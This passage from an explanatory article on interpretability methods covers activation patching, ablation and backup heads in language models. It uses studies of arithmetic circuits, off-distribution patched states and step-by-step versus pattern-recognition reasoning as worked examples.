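Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect sums. The incorrect sums had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

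An arithmetic error may therefore come from too little support for the right answer rather than from a broken step that patching could locate. Almost any change that adds support could then correct the error, including one made much earlier. About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were specific to it, so choosing subtraction instead of addition partly determines which neurons do the calculation. This makes planning harder to separate from procedure. These results cover only calculations with two numbers, each read by the model as a single token.

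Training can also change how much an answer depends on the steps before it. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version restated the equation after every operation, while another listed only the operations.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct answers with incorrect steps |
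|---|---|---|
| Equation restated after every operation | 97.3% | 0% |
| Operations listed, equation never restated | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| Answer only | 56.4% | – |

The researchers then replaced some of the models' operations with random ones, such as "add 5 to both sides". These don't change x, but a model that works step by step has to undo them. When each operation had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced, the version that restated the equation got 190 answers right and the version that never restated it got 428. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the version that restated every step tended to solve that one instead.

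Nadgir and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning and pattern recognition as two ends of a spectrum. The expression prompt should work well on a model at the step-by-step end, because its later steps follow from the most recent expression. A model at the pattern-recognition end might ignore the correct expression and repeat its error, even if that error came from misreading the problem. The table would then wrongly classify the error as a procedure failure. Supplying an expression with a different answer would show whether the model uses the expression it is given.

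### Checking what a patch does

A patch can create a state that the model would never produce on its own. Grant and colleagues show this with a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, and a patch takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods moved the hidden states of real models away from their natural range.

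A patch can move a model's internal state outside its natural range, which is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. But in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, a patch changed the output by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. When they moved the patched state back among natural ones, the effect disappeared. They recommend reporting how far patches move states from their natural range and repeating each patch in different contexts.

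*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, measures this distance as:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural states. The library flags a patch if its distance is above 2, and treats it as suspect if it also produces at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The threshold needs calibrating because distances grow with the number of dimensions. If natural states vary in 4,096 independent directions, a typical one has a distance of about 64.

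*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt push models into unnatural states, and recommends replacing tokens with similar ones instead. Changing "small eggs" to "speckled eggs" follows this advice.

The early patch should change only part of a state, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can give a convincing but false explanation. The chosen part may combine information that later layers ignore with a dormant direction, one that affects the output but doesn't normally vary. To check for this, a researcher can remove the ignored component and repeat the patch. If the effect disappears, it depended on the combination.

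A donor state may also carry the answer itself. To detect this, Nikankin and colleagues chose donors with different answers and tracked both. For 226 − 68 = 158 and a donor of 21 + 17 = 38, their measure is:

effect = ½ × [(new P(38) − old P(38)) / old P(38) + (old P(158) − new P(158)) / new P(158)]

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 1 to 3 per cent and lowers that of 158 from 90 to 60 per cent. The effect is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. In a repair test, the researcher would also track the correct answer for the failed run. With the 20-egg donor, an answer of 26 would mean the patch had carried over the donor's answer, while 18 would mean the model had used the numbers from the failed run's problem.

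Ablating a component can understate its role if backup components compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across many later layers in different models, although it was imperfect and noisy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After reading that Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a drink, the model should name Mary. Ablating the three heads that normally supply the name reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate.

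Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each remaining component twice:

backup score = effect of ablating it with the main heads off − effect of ablating it with them on

This score distinguished the eight known backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are already active before any ablation. On their account, these components push against the main one all the time, and ablating the main one removes what they were pushing against. They tested this on true-or-false statements by changing the main component's signal in steps:

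contribution of the other component = its own part + γ × λ

A λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the signals for the true and false versions, and −1 is the signal for the opposite version. A negative γ means that the component counteracts the main one. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at two others fairly well. A component that switched on only after a failure would more likely show a sudden jump.

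In the duck problem, ablating a head that copies the five may not correct the answer of 8, because another head may also supply the five, so a failed repair is weak evidence that the head played no part. Ablating other candidate heads while the first is off would show whether they share its role, and weakening the first head gradually would show whether the others were already active before the ablation.

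A repair can also work somewhere other than where the fault began. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where patching located a fact with where changing the model's weights altered it. After accounting for the choice of layer, the patching results explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the match between patching results and editing success depended on the model, with a correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

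As a check, the researcher can reverse the patch by copying states from the failed run into the speckled run and looking for places where this changes the answer from 18 to 8. Patching the clause's own tokens reveals little, because copying all of their states at the first layer recreates the problem with small eggs. Later tokens are more informative, since the earliest layer at which copying their states produces 8 shows when the fault, or its result, first reaches them.

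Heimersheim and Nanda also describe path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only one later component. They recommend it for testing whether a component affects the output directly or through another component. Here it could distinguish a head that passes the five straight into the calculation from one that first changes the plan.
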